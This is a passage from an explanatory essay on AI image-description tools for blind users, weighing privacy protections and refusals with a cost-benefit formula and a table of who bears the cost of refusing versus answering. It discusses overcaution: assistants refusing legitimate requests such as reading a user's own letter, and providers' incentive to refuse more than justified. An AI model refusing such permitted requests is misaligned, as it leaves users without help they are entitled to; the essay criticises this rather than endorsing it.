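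Protective perturbations also conflict with the defences meant to help blind people. Rotating the protected pictures cut the share of "Unknown" answers from 93.0 to 62.0 percent, and a filter or a robust encoder could weaken the protection too. These defences can't distinguish an owner's changes from a fraudster's, because both are altered pixel values. Owners who want to keep some details private but still include blind people can more simply write alt text describing what they are willing to share.

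### Strict or permissive by default?

Base rates matter for refusals as well as for attack detectors. Suppose that a share *q* of requests of some kind comes from abusers, and that a refusal stops a fraction *s* of them, while the others turn to another tool. Each abuse that the refusal stops prevents a harm *H*, and each honest request it blocks costs the user a benefit *B*. Refusing by default does more good than harm if

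*qsH* > (1 − *q*)*B*

If one request in 10,000 is abusive and refusing them all stops every abuser, refusal is worthwhile only if the harm from an abusive request is at least about 10,000 times the benefit of a legitimate one. If half the abusers use an open model instead, the harm has to be at least about 20,000 times the benefit.

Naming a private person from a photograph may meet that test. The harm can include stalking or violence, and it falls on someone outside the conversation who can't object. A mistaken match can hurt an innocent person, and a blind user has little chance of noticing the mistake.

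The case for answering is much stronger when the user would bear both the harm from an answer and the loss from a refusal. A blind woman who wants her own letter read or her own face described is asking for what sighted adults get without anyone's permission, and refusing her protects nobody else.

Answering has drawbacks too, since the model in the diary study often misread text. Be My Eyes told its testers not to rely on Be My AI for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street, and offered to connect them to a volunteer. This approach keeps the information available, but users have to check it themselves, and any volunteer they ask sees whatever is in the picture.

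| Request | Who pays if the software refuses | Who pays if the software answers |
|---|---|---|
| "What does this stranger look like?" | The blind user, who misses what sighted people can see | The stranger, if the description is biased or wrong |
| "What is this stranger's name?" | The blind user, who may not recognise an acquaintance | The stranger, who may be stalked or mistaken for someone else |
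| "What does my letter say?" | The user, who has to show it to somebody | The user, who may act on a misreading |
| "What are the letters in this CAPTCHA?" | The blind user, who may be locked out | The website, which may admit automated accounts |
| "What is the total on this receipt?", in a picture that the owner has protected | The blind reader, who can't learn what sighted visitors can read | The owner, who loses some control over machine collection |

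Providers have an incentive to be stricter than these losses in usefulness justify. A wrong or intrusive answer can bring a complaint or a lawsuit, while a user who is refused may give up, and the provider may never learn what harm the refusal did.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest letting users adjust the level of privacy protection, for example by location. That works for a person's own letters and medicines, but not for deciding whether software should name strangers, because the stranger doesn't control the setting.
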